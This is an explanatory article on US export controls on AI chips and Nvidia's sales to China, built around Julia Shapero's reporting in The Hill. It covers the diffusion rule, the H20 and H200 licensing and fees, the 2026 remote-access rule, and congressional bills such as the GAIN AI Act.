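# Julia Shapero's reporting on AI chip export controls and Nvidia's sales to China

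## Who is Julia Shapero, and what was the AI diffusion rule?

Julia Shapero is a staff writer at The Hill, a Washington news outlet that covers Congress and the federal government. She writes its Technology newsletter, and her author page describes her beat as the intersection of technology and cryptocurrency with politics, including artificial intelligence, social media and antitrust lawsuits. She was previously a breaking news reporter for The Hill and Axios. She studied political science at UCLA and has a master's degree from Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism, where she covered Congress and elections for USA Today, United Press International and other outlets.

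Shapero's beat includes the long dispute over which chips Nvidia may sell to China. The California company's processors train and run many of the world's large AI models. Washington has limited the sales since 2022, and two administrations have rewritten the limits several times. The dispute was continuing on November 30, 2026, when PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) described a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as stirring debate over whether the United States does enough to keep its advanced chips from China. The broadest limit was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. The Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply, and Shapero was reporting on the resulting confusion a year later.

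### How an export control on a chip works

Export controls are government rules on which goods and technology may go abroad, to whom and on what terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for commercial products such as chips. BIS keeps a list of controlled products, each with a classification number. Before selling a chip abroad, a company looks up its number and checks the destination, buyer and intended use against the regulations. Some combinations require an export license, or government permission for that sale. BIS can grant the license, attach conditions or refuse, and for some destinations it announces in advance that it will refuse by default.

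The obligation still applies when a chip is resold abroad. A distributor in Malaysia needs permission to resell a controlled processor to a buyer in China, just as an exporter in California does. The obligation also covers chips made in Taiwan if the design or the manufacturing equipment relies on American technology.

Performance thresholds decide which chips need a license. Under the BIS rule of October 2022, a chip needed one only if it met two thresholds. The first was a computing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. It met both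 thresholds, but Nvidia had to get below only one to avoid the license requirement. The company cut the data rate to 400 gigabytes per second, left the computing speed unchanged and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It did much the same with its next chip, the H100. The Fortune reporter Christiaan Hetzner (2023), in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*, called this "a clever tweak" by a company that stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

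BIS closed that route in October 2023, in a package that also tightened controls on chipmaking equipment, according to *What to Know about the U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports* (Henshall, 2023). BIS dropped the data-rate test, so a computing score of 4,800 alone was enough to restrict a chip. It also added a lower band, starting at 2,400 for most designs, and a measure of performance per square millimeter of silicon, to keep companies from avoiding the rules with chips just below the main threshold.

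Nvidia also made a chip that fell below the lower band, the H20, which scores 2,368 against roughly 15,800 for the H100. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank on technology policy, notes that Nvidia designed the H20 specifically to comply with the controls. The thresholds did not cover memory speed, which matters a good deal for inference (running a finished model), and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. When a threshold is published, the manufacturer knows exactly how much to remove and is free to improve whatever the threshold does not measure. This is a large part of why the H20 later became the subject of a separate dispute.

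The 2023 rule also required a license to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company operated.

### What the diffusion rule did

In much of the world, an ordinary local buyer still needed no license, and chips sold there could reach China through resale or smuggling. Chinese customers could also use them remotely over a network. The Biden administration responded on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office, when BIS issued the AI diffusion framework as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has finished collecting comments. A further rule, on due diligence for advanced chips, followed two days later, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). According to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the two rules worked together to close off China's access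 to advanced computing.

The diffusion rule required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement depending on the country. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, faced virtually no restriction. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could get no advanced chips. Nearly everyone else could buy them up to a national cap. ITIF counted 120 countries in this middle group and noted that it included close partners such as Israel, India and Singapore.

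India shows how the caps would have worked. BIS set them in computing power, so that a country could not get around its limit by buying fewer but faster chips. India's allowance for 2025 through 2027 was 790 million points on the scale that gives an H100 about 15,800, or roughly 50,000 H100s. There were several ways past that figure, which the White House described in a fact sheet on the day of the announcement:

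- Small orders did not count. A buyer could take up to about 1,700 advanced chips without a license and without using any of the national allowance. SiliconANGLE's *Biden administration announces new AI chip export controls* (2025) presented this as the rule's first purpose, a faster path for modest purchases.
- The Indian government could sign an arrangement with Washington on export controls and technology security. That would have doubled the cap, to about 100,000 chips.
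- An Indian data-center company could apply for the status of a trusted buyer. If it met the American security requirements, it could acquire up to about 320,000 chips over two years. The Japan Times (2025) reported that such buyers would also have to accept human rights standards.
- An American cloud company with a similar status could build in India without drawing on India's cap, provided that it kept no more than 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing capacity there.

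The cap therefore most restricted buyers with no special status whose government had no agreement. A single approved company could have obtained more than three times what the state gained through diplomacy. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to balance control over the technology, promotion of American products and leverage for deals between governments. All three aims are visible in the Indian case. Pursuing them together made the rule complex. A buyer in Mumbai, for example, had to know its own status, its supplier's status and how much of the national allowance other buyers had already used.

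The rule also introduced the first US export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without needing the chips and months of training that produced it. BIS required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, setting the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training. Models with openly published weights were exempt. In a second analysis, *The AI Diffusion Framework*, CSIS called the combination a "full-stack approach" because it covered the cloud and theft of weights as well as hardware.

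### The argument over the rule

Supporters argued mainly that the rule would keep chips from reaching China through other countries. Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) says the rule was meant to close back doors through which Chinese firms could get American chips. NTD's *Federal Government Announces New Export Restrictions on AI Tech* reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and a senior official made a similar case at the launch, saying the rule would curb smuggling and remote access, which means using chips in a foreign data center over a network without importing them. Caps on the number of chips a country may hold help in a way that a ban on sales to China cannot, because they limit how many chips a front company in a small country can pass on and provide a known limit against which an unusual volume of orders stands out.

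Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, defended the controls on model weights. According to Dille in the trade outlet MeriTalk, Carson compared the weights to missile blueprints, which the United States would not send to countries collaborating with China. Carson added that the controls still had to account for open models. This was a fair criticism of the rule as written, because a Chinese laboratory can download an openly published model without permission.

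Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also wanted to keep the rule but thought its exemption for small orders was too loose. An exempt order could include 1,700 H100s, which cost about $40 million, and a smuggler could place several such orders through different companies without any license review. Anthropic asked for a lower threshold in the capped countries and more money for BIS to enforce the rule.

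Nvidia opposed the rule before it was published. On January 9 its vice president Ned Finkle urged President Biden not to preempt the incoming president with a policy that would harm the US economy. In its statement on the finished rule, Nvidia objected to its length (more than 200 pages) and secret drafting, and argued that mainstream computing had prospered because the government did not dictate its design and sale. The company's central claim, quoted in Fortune (2025), was that the rules "would do nothing to enhance US security" and would weaken American competitiveness. Nvidia had an obvious interest, since the caps applied to its customers in some 120 countries. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, US scraps Biden administration’s curb on AI chip exports* (2025) reports that Microsoft and Oracle also complained that the rule would hamper their business abroad without achieving its aim. Microsoft's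 president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that middle-tier countries would doubt whether they could rely on American supply and would look elsewhere, which would benefit China's AI industry.

Seven Republican senators, including Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, made the same point in an April 2025 letter asking the administration to withdraw the rule. They warned that buyers under a cap would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes. At a hearing in May, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the plan "would have handed over key markets to China", as MeriTalk reported. Ricketts and Cruz were concerned about who would supply India or the Gulf states, and neither was arguing for sales to China.

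The strength of this objection depends on whether China had chips to offer. CSIS thought Huawei, the Chinese technology company whose Ascend processors are the main domestic alternative, could not replace Nvidia in the short term because it remained at least one to two generations behind. If so, a country whose chip imports were capped in 2025 had few other suppliers, and the danger the senators described was some years off. CSIS was more concerned about damage to relations with allies and partners. Ranking countries such as Israel and Singapore below eighteen others harms those relations whether or not Huawei can supply them with chips.

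### Withdrawal without a repeal

Companies were to start complying on May 15, 2025. On May 7, news broke that the Trump administration would scrap the rule, which Gulf governments had lobbied against, and on May 13 the Commerce Department announced the decision. AP's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* attributes the decision to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. The department said the requirements would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. Law firms described the legal change more narrowly than the headlines suggested. Steptoe told clients that BIS would not enforce the rule while it completed the rescission and worked on a replacement. An update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* likewise says that BIS had begun a rescission, which a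 later notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, would make formal.

Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department also said using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. That would include a Chinese chip in a Malaysian data center, for example. The claim rests on a provision that forbids anyone to deal in an item knowing that its production broke the controls, and on a presumption that advanced Chinese chips depend on American tools or designs for which nobody obtained a license. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the warning covered advanced chips from any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the countries concerned. The department also promised a warning about letting American chips be used to train Chinese AI models.

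BIS published a list of red flags for diversion, the rerouting of chips to buyers who aren't allowed to have them. According to Reed Smith, these include sudden spikes in orders, residential addresses and customers without a data center that could run the chips they bought. BIS advised sellers to vet customers, collect end-use certificates and look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. This was much less restrictive than a national cap because it let sellers judge whether a red flag had an innocent explanation.

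The promised repeal did not come quickly. In June 2025 Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce Department official, told a government advisory committee that the situation was "really scary" because the rule was still on the books. "Either fix it or don't," she said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). At least one consultant was not yet comfortable advising clients to ignore the rule. By July, two industry sources had told Semafor that the administration might drop the replacement altogether, according to *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*. The Commerce Department later said it was formalizing a different approach. When press reports likened this approach to the diffusion rule, the department said "We will not" return to it, according to Tom's Hardware. The outlet describes licenses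 for the United Arab Emirates that required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar the country spent on its own. Such terms give the United States the kind of leverage the diffusion rule sought, but through individual deals and without a published cap.

By the end of May 2026, BIS had apparently neither formally repealed the diffusion rule nor issued a general replacement. The rule's worldwide license requirement had absorbed a 2023 requirement covering sales to companies with Chinese parents, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, it was unclear how much of the 2023 requirement still applied. Asia Times reports that Chinese technology companies used this uncertainty to buy high-end Nvidia processors through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. On Sunday, May 31, BIS issued guidance that such sales need a license and had needed one all along. If that reading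 is right, some sellers may have spent a year breaking a rule they thought was not in effect. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says it is unclear how many chips were shipped in that time.

Shapero covered the guidance the next day, June 1, in The Hill's *US moves to close potential AI chip sales loophole* (2026). She reported that the department said it had received questions about whether parts of the 2023 requirement were still in force. She traced the confusion to the "rollout and later rescission" of the diffusion rule, which she described as a tiered system for deciding how many advanced chips countries could buy. Her wording is more careful than some other outlets'. NTD wrote that the Commerce Department had created the opening with its May 2025 announcement, and Asia Times described a year-old loophole. Shapero called it a "potential loophole"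 and described the department as clarifying an existing requirement, which leaves open whether the law had ever permitted the sales.

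## How did the government restrict and then license Nvidia's sales to China?

The diffusion rule dealt with chips that might reach China through other countries. The Trump administration handled Nvidia's direct sales to China separately, first blocking them and then allowing them in return for payment. In early 2025 the H20 was the most capable AI chip an American company could legally sell in China. By the end of that year the president had approved sales of the H200 there, which scores nearly seven times as high on the BIS computing scale.

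### The H20: blocked in April 2025, released in July

Officials had worked for months on new curbs on the H20, but they put the plan on hold in early April 2025, shortly after Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. This account comes from two anonymous sources in an NPR story carried by OPB, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown* (2025). The timing does not prove that the dinner influenced the decision.

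The reprieve ended about a week later, in mid-April, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. The government notified the company directly instead of publishing a regulation, and Nvidia disclosed the change in a securities filing. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered the MI308, a similar chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD. Nvidia said it would take a $5.5 billion charge, and its shares fell almost 7 percent in after-hours trading. The charge was large because Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and could not easily sell its inventory elsewhere. Although the government could still approve licenses, the requirement worked as a ban for the next three months.

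On July 14 Nvidia said it was preparing to resume sales and that the government "has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). The license requirement stayed in place, but officials had told Nvidia in advance that they would approve its applications.

The administration cited competition and trade as reasons for allowing the sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers already had an equivalent chip, so a ban would only reduce Nvidia's sales and push customers toward suppliers outside the United States. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, likewise said the sales would help the United States compete with Huawei, according to an AP story in Newsday. According to *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*, from the education company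 DeepLearning.AI, the White House also tied the decision partly to rare-earth magnets, which manufacturers need for electric motors and which come mostly from China.

These reasons are hard to reconcile. Beijing had little reason to bargain for the H20 if Huawei already made an equivalent chip in quantity. If Beijing was willing to trade magnets for it, Chinese manufacturers presumably could not yet meet demand. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that some members of Congress objected to negotiating export controls with China at all.

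### Fifteen percent of revenue

Nvidia received its assurance in July but no licenses until August. On August 8, an American official told Reuters that the Commerce Department had begun issuing them. Reuters' *US starts issuing licences to Nvidia to export H20 chips to China* says it was unclear how many had been issued, which customers they covered and what the shipments were worth.

The following Monday, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China. No statute or published regulation set the rate, and the Associated Press's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) called the arrangement "potentially unconstitutional". The government might receive $3 billion if Chinese demand for the H20 reached $20 billion, according to a Bernstein Research note cited by The Spokesman-Review.

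The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a payment of 15 cents on every dollar of export sales looks very much like one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, from which BIS takes its main authority, also bars the government from charging a fee for considering a license application. The administration could reply that the companies had agreed to pay, but an agreement is less voluntary when the other party decides whether the sale may happen. Nvidia and AMD had little reason to challenge the payment in court, since a victory might have led to the loss of their licenses. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) reported similar unease among former government officials.

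In public the administration mostly defended the deal as policy. According to Fortune (2025), Bessent and the White House said that it raised "no national security concerns" because it covered only less advanced chips, and officials presented it as a creative way to balance trade and technology policy. This does not answer the legal objection, and it raises another. There was a security reason to require a license only if the H20 was dangerous, and a payment to the Treasury would not make a dangerous chip safer. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) reported disbelief among experts in security, economics and law. Some experts in Fortune's account worried more that the government could press companies in other industries into similar arrangements.

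### The H200 decision of December 2025

Trump went much further on December 8, 2025, when he announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China and that the government would take 25 percent. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) described the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Trump had first considered the B30, a chip from the newer Blackwell generation. Blackwell chips remained off limits. Tom's Hardware's *Trump approves Nvidia H200 exports to China, with 25% fee attached* reported that the approval covered only "approved customers" and that AMD and Intel stood to benefit from the same policy.

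The president's post did not amend the regulation, and until BIS acted, it still presumed that it would deny any application to sell the H200 in China. BIS changed that policy on January 13, 2026, with a final rule that took effect two days later, without public comment. BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip falls below two limits, a computing score of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both. The memory limit closes the gap in the earlier thresholds that Nvidia had exploited with the H20. In BIS's announcement, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

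### What an exporter must show under the January rule

BIS's rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), requires applicants to submit three main kinds of evidence. Applications without this evidence still face the presumption of denial.

The applicant must report how many units of the chip it has shipped to customers in the United States and certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, existing or new. It must also certify that the chips for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The total computing power of a given model sent to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received since that model went on sale.

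The cap could allow large sales to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that Nvidia may have sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post. On that estimate, China could receive up to half that number, or 1 million. The H200 has the same computing score as the H100, so this would be about twenty times the allowance that the diffusion rule set for India through 2027. BIS can still refuse any application, but the ceiling rises with every H200 that Nvidia sells in the United States. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its allowance under this formula would be zero, and Nvidia therefore has little reason to design another H20.

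In the next part of the application, which concerns the buyer, the exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that no blacklisted party will get remote access to them. It also provides the buyer's procedures for screening customers, describes the site's physical security and lists the remote users it expects from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application. Much of this information comes from the Chinese customer through a company that wants to make the sale. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", which leaves open how it would inspect a data center in China.

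Finally, an independent laboratory tests the chips before they leave the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country, do the work there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It tests a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips' computing score, memory speed, memory capacity and data exchange rate with other chips are no higher than the application stated. This would catch an exporter who shipped a better chip under the H200's name, but it doesn't show who will use the chip afterward.

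BIS expected the change to add about 100 license applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

### How an export fee became an import tariff

The testing requirement also gave the government a way to collect its 25 percent. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and could go straight to China. The January rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial. An H200 for a Chinese customer therefore has to enter the United States first, which makes it an import that the government may tax.

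On January 14, the day after BIS issued the rule, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on some semiconductors. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) described the tariff as the next step in opening the Chinese market to Nvidia. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the license rule. The license rule does not mention a payment.

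On the $20 billion of sales in Bernstein's example, the government would collect $5 billion at the 25 percent rate instead of $3 billion, leaving Nvidia $15 billion instead of $17 billion before costs. The government could collect somewhat less, because a tariff applies to the value declared at entry, which may be lower than the final price in China.

The tariff is much easier to defend legally than the August agreement because the Constitution bans taxes on exports, not imports. A challenger could still argue that the government requires the chips to pass through the United States only to turn an export tax into an import tax. The government can reply that testing the chips there serves a separate purpose.

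There is also an economic objection to the 25 percent charge. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) supported the sales because they would move money from Chinese competitors to American companies and pay for research on the next generation of chips. The charge works against both aims because Nvidia must either keep less to spend on research or raise its prices, which makes Huawei's chips more attractive.

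### Beijing as a reluctant buyer

US approval did not guarantee that Chinese companies would order the chips. When Trump announced the H200 decision, Beijing had already told companies not to use American technology, and Reuters said it was unclear whether any new sales would follow. In early January, before BIS published its rule, Nusca (2026), in *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*, relayed a report that the Chinese government had asked companies to pause their H200 orders. Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

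Beijing's reluctance complicates the administration's case. Bessent and Sacks had argued that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips and take business from Huawei. A Chinese government that wants its own chip industry can discourage purchases for the same reason. It can still let its AI companies buy what they cannot get at home and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei.

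*Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that, by late November 2026, documents had shown that the administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. But Beijing is holding back its companies, so the number of chips delivered could be far smaller than the number licensed. No reliable public count of either has emerged.

### Chinese companies abroad: the rules of 2026

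Chinese companies could also buy American chips through foreign subsidiaries or rent them in data centers abroad. The guidance of May 31, 2026, which Shapero covered the next day, stated that sales to the subsidiaries needed a license. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials feared the chips bought through subsidiaries included Blackwells, which Trump had excluded from the December decision.

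BIS could support the guidance by citing its own January rule, which says that the agency "maintains" a presumption of denial for sales to such companies outside China. The wording suggests that BIS thought the requirement was still in force, although a policy for judging applications does not by itself require anyone to apply.

The guidance did not cover renting chips. In mid-November BIS released an interim final rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal around Huang, who had resigned as chief executive on November 12. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that Huang had acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore. McQue (2026),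 in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported for NPR that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

Under the new rule, a seller needs a license to sell advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how this works. The threshold is a combined computing score of 12 million, roughly 760 H200s. The rule counts linked data centers together, so operators cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites. The rule also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese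 companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires exporters to get a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. In addition, BIS formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights, and restored earlier license requirements for some countries. This came eighteen months after the administration announced that it was dropping the diffusion rule. The legal uncertainty that Shapero described in June lasted for most of that time, and some of it remains. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote access "contestable", so data centers that served Chinese customers before November may still have to argue about whether they broke the law.

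BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The Commerce Department was then being criticised for lax enforcement and for its closeness to Nvidia. Sources told CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The White House may have wanted another department to write the rule because of this criticism, but the announcement gives no explanation.

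Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23. By the end of the month, the Commerce Department had placed restrictions on seven Asian companies, and federal investigators were examining whether anyone had illegally rerouted chips, according to Nash. Nvidia announced its own compliance measures on November 30, according to the Al Jazeera report *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Companies that rent out computing power on Nvidia's chips will have to use a tool that verifies their users' identities and locations. Nvidia also said it would apply the Commerce Department's licensing rule to data centers worldwide that serve restricted countries.

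The second of these promises adds little, since the November rule already binds Nvidia. User verification could matter more, because the rule depends on what a seller knows about how its chips are used, and a chipmaker usually knows only which company bought them. If the tool works and Nvidia receives the results, the company will find it harder to say later that it did not know who was renting its processors.

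## How has Congress tried to limit the sales?

The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign trade, but Congress has delegated most decisions about commercial exports to the executive branch through laws including the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. To take back a decision, Congress must pass a new law, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Members can also write letters, request records, hold hearings and, if their party controls the committee, issue subpoenas, which can bring out facts or embarrass an official but do not stop shipments.

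For years Congress had little reason to restrict sales further. Khawam (2026) writes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the two parties had long agreed that restricting China's access to the best AI chips was essential to the American lead, until the Trump administration upended that agreement. Most of the main bills came after the administration agreed in July 2025 to license the H20.

### Letters and requests for records

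Four days after Nvidia announced that agreement, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, objected in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Hill, Shapero's outlet, covered the letter in *Top Republican on House China panel questions reversal of Nvidia chip curbs*. Moolenaar also requested a briefing on how the department would handle Nvidia's applications, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China* (2025) reports that five Democratic senators, including Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, also wrote to criticize the decision. Senator Jeanne Shaheen asked what the administration had sought and secured in return.

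After the H200 decision in December, Warren led a group of senators in a letter reminding Lutnick that he had argued for stronger export controls at his confirmation hearing, according to the Office of Senator Wyden's *Wyden, Colleagues Press Lutnick on Administration's Decision* (2025). Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then asked BIS for information about the decision, according to California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*.

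On December 11, Warren also called for Jensen Huang and Lutnick to testify, as Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) reported. Democrats were in the minority in both chambers and could not compel them to appear. Huang testified before Warren's committee almost a year later, after the scandal over his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive.

### The GAIN AI Act and the 2025 defense bill

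The first serious attempt to legislate was the GAIN AI Act. Before getting a license to export advanced chips, a company would have to confirm that American customers had already had the chance to buy them. An early version also covered sales to allies, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who led the effort, revised the bill in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025) describes the new text as giving Americans priority over buyers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

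Supporters argued that chips were scarce, so every advanced chip sold abroad was one that an American company or laboratory could not use. Nvidia said that it did not put American customers behind foreign ones and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. If that is true, the priority rule would have had little direct effect on Nvidia's sales, since no American order would have been waiting. The company would still have faced paperwork and delay, and foreign customers might have worried about losing their place in the queue. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* also objected that the bill would reach older chips designed to comply with earlier limits, which in its view posed no threat to national security. Moolenaar objected to the H20, one such chip, because he believed it did pose a threat.

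Banks and his allies attached the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a measure in the final text is very likely to become law. The Senate passed its version with the chip provision in October 2025 (LaRoss, 2025, *Senate passes investment, export control measures in defense bill*). The House version had no equivalent, so the provision was at risk of being dropped when negotiators merged the two. House members introduced their own GAIN AI Act on October 30, hours after Trump said he had discussed Nvidia's processors with China's president, Xi Jinping (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks*).

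Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act with White House support, and negotiators left it out. 3DTested's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* noted that the victory was worth less than it seemed, because Beijing was itself keeping Nvidia's products out. Banks was still urging Congress to pass the act in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026), but it has not become law. BIS's January rule requires a certification about American orders that comes close to the bill's central idea, but BIS can drop that requirement without asking Congress.

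### From priority for Americans to a ban

On December 4, 2025, as the GAIN AI Act was failing, senators led by Republican Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Democrat Chris Coons of Delaware introduced the Secure and Feasible Exports Act, or SAFE Chips Act. It would order the Commerce Department to refuse, for at least 30 months, licenses for any chip more powerful than those already approved for China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025). The Edge Singapore quoted an Nvidia spokesperson as replying that nonmilitary businesses everywhere "should be able to choose the American technology stack". Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China four days after the bill was introduced.

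Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on December 19. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compares it to the way Congress oversees arms sales. The government would have to notify Congress before any chip at least as capable as the H20 was sold to an adversary, and lawmakers would have 30 days to review the sale. Mast's committee approved the bill with bipartisan support on January 21, 2026. The approved text would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

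Congress's record on arms sales is somewhat discouraging for the bill's supporters. To block an arms sale after notification, both chambers must pass a resolution that the president can veto, and Congress has never stopped a sale this way. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override. A similar review of chip sales would probably do more to inform Congress than to block sales. Members would learn about a proposed sale before the chips left, which they could not count on when BIS approved the H200 licenses. They might have many applications to review, though, because BIS expected its January rule to add roughly two a week.

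In February 2026 Banks and Warren proposed a two-year ban on Blackwell sales to China in a bill that Warren called a "re-work" of the GAIN AI Act, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). The ban would not depend on a later vote. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was then lobbying Congress on the issue, so the AI industry was not united behind Nvidia. The White House and David Sacks sided with Huang.

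### Tracking chips and controlling the machines that make them

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to address smuggling. The original bill would have required chipmakers to build location-verification technology into chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Republican Tom Cotton of Arkansas led a similar effort in the Senate, and Warren said in February 2026 that she would join him.

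In August 2025 Nvidia publicly opposed building back doors and kill switches into chips because it said hackers could use them. Location checks need neither, but they do need software or hardware that reports where a chip is, and foreign customers may not see much difference between that and a back door. The current version of the bill is more flexible, as the Commerce Department could require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The user-verification tool that Nvidia announced on November 30 can also track processors for US government audits, so the company has already moved some way toward what the bill would require.

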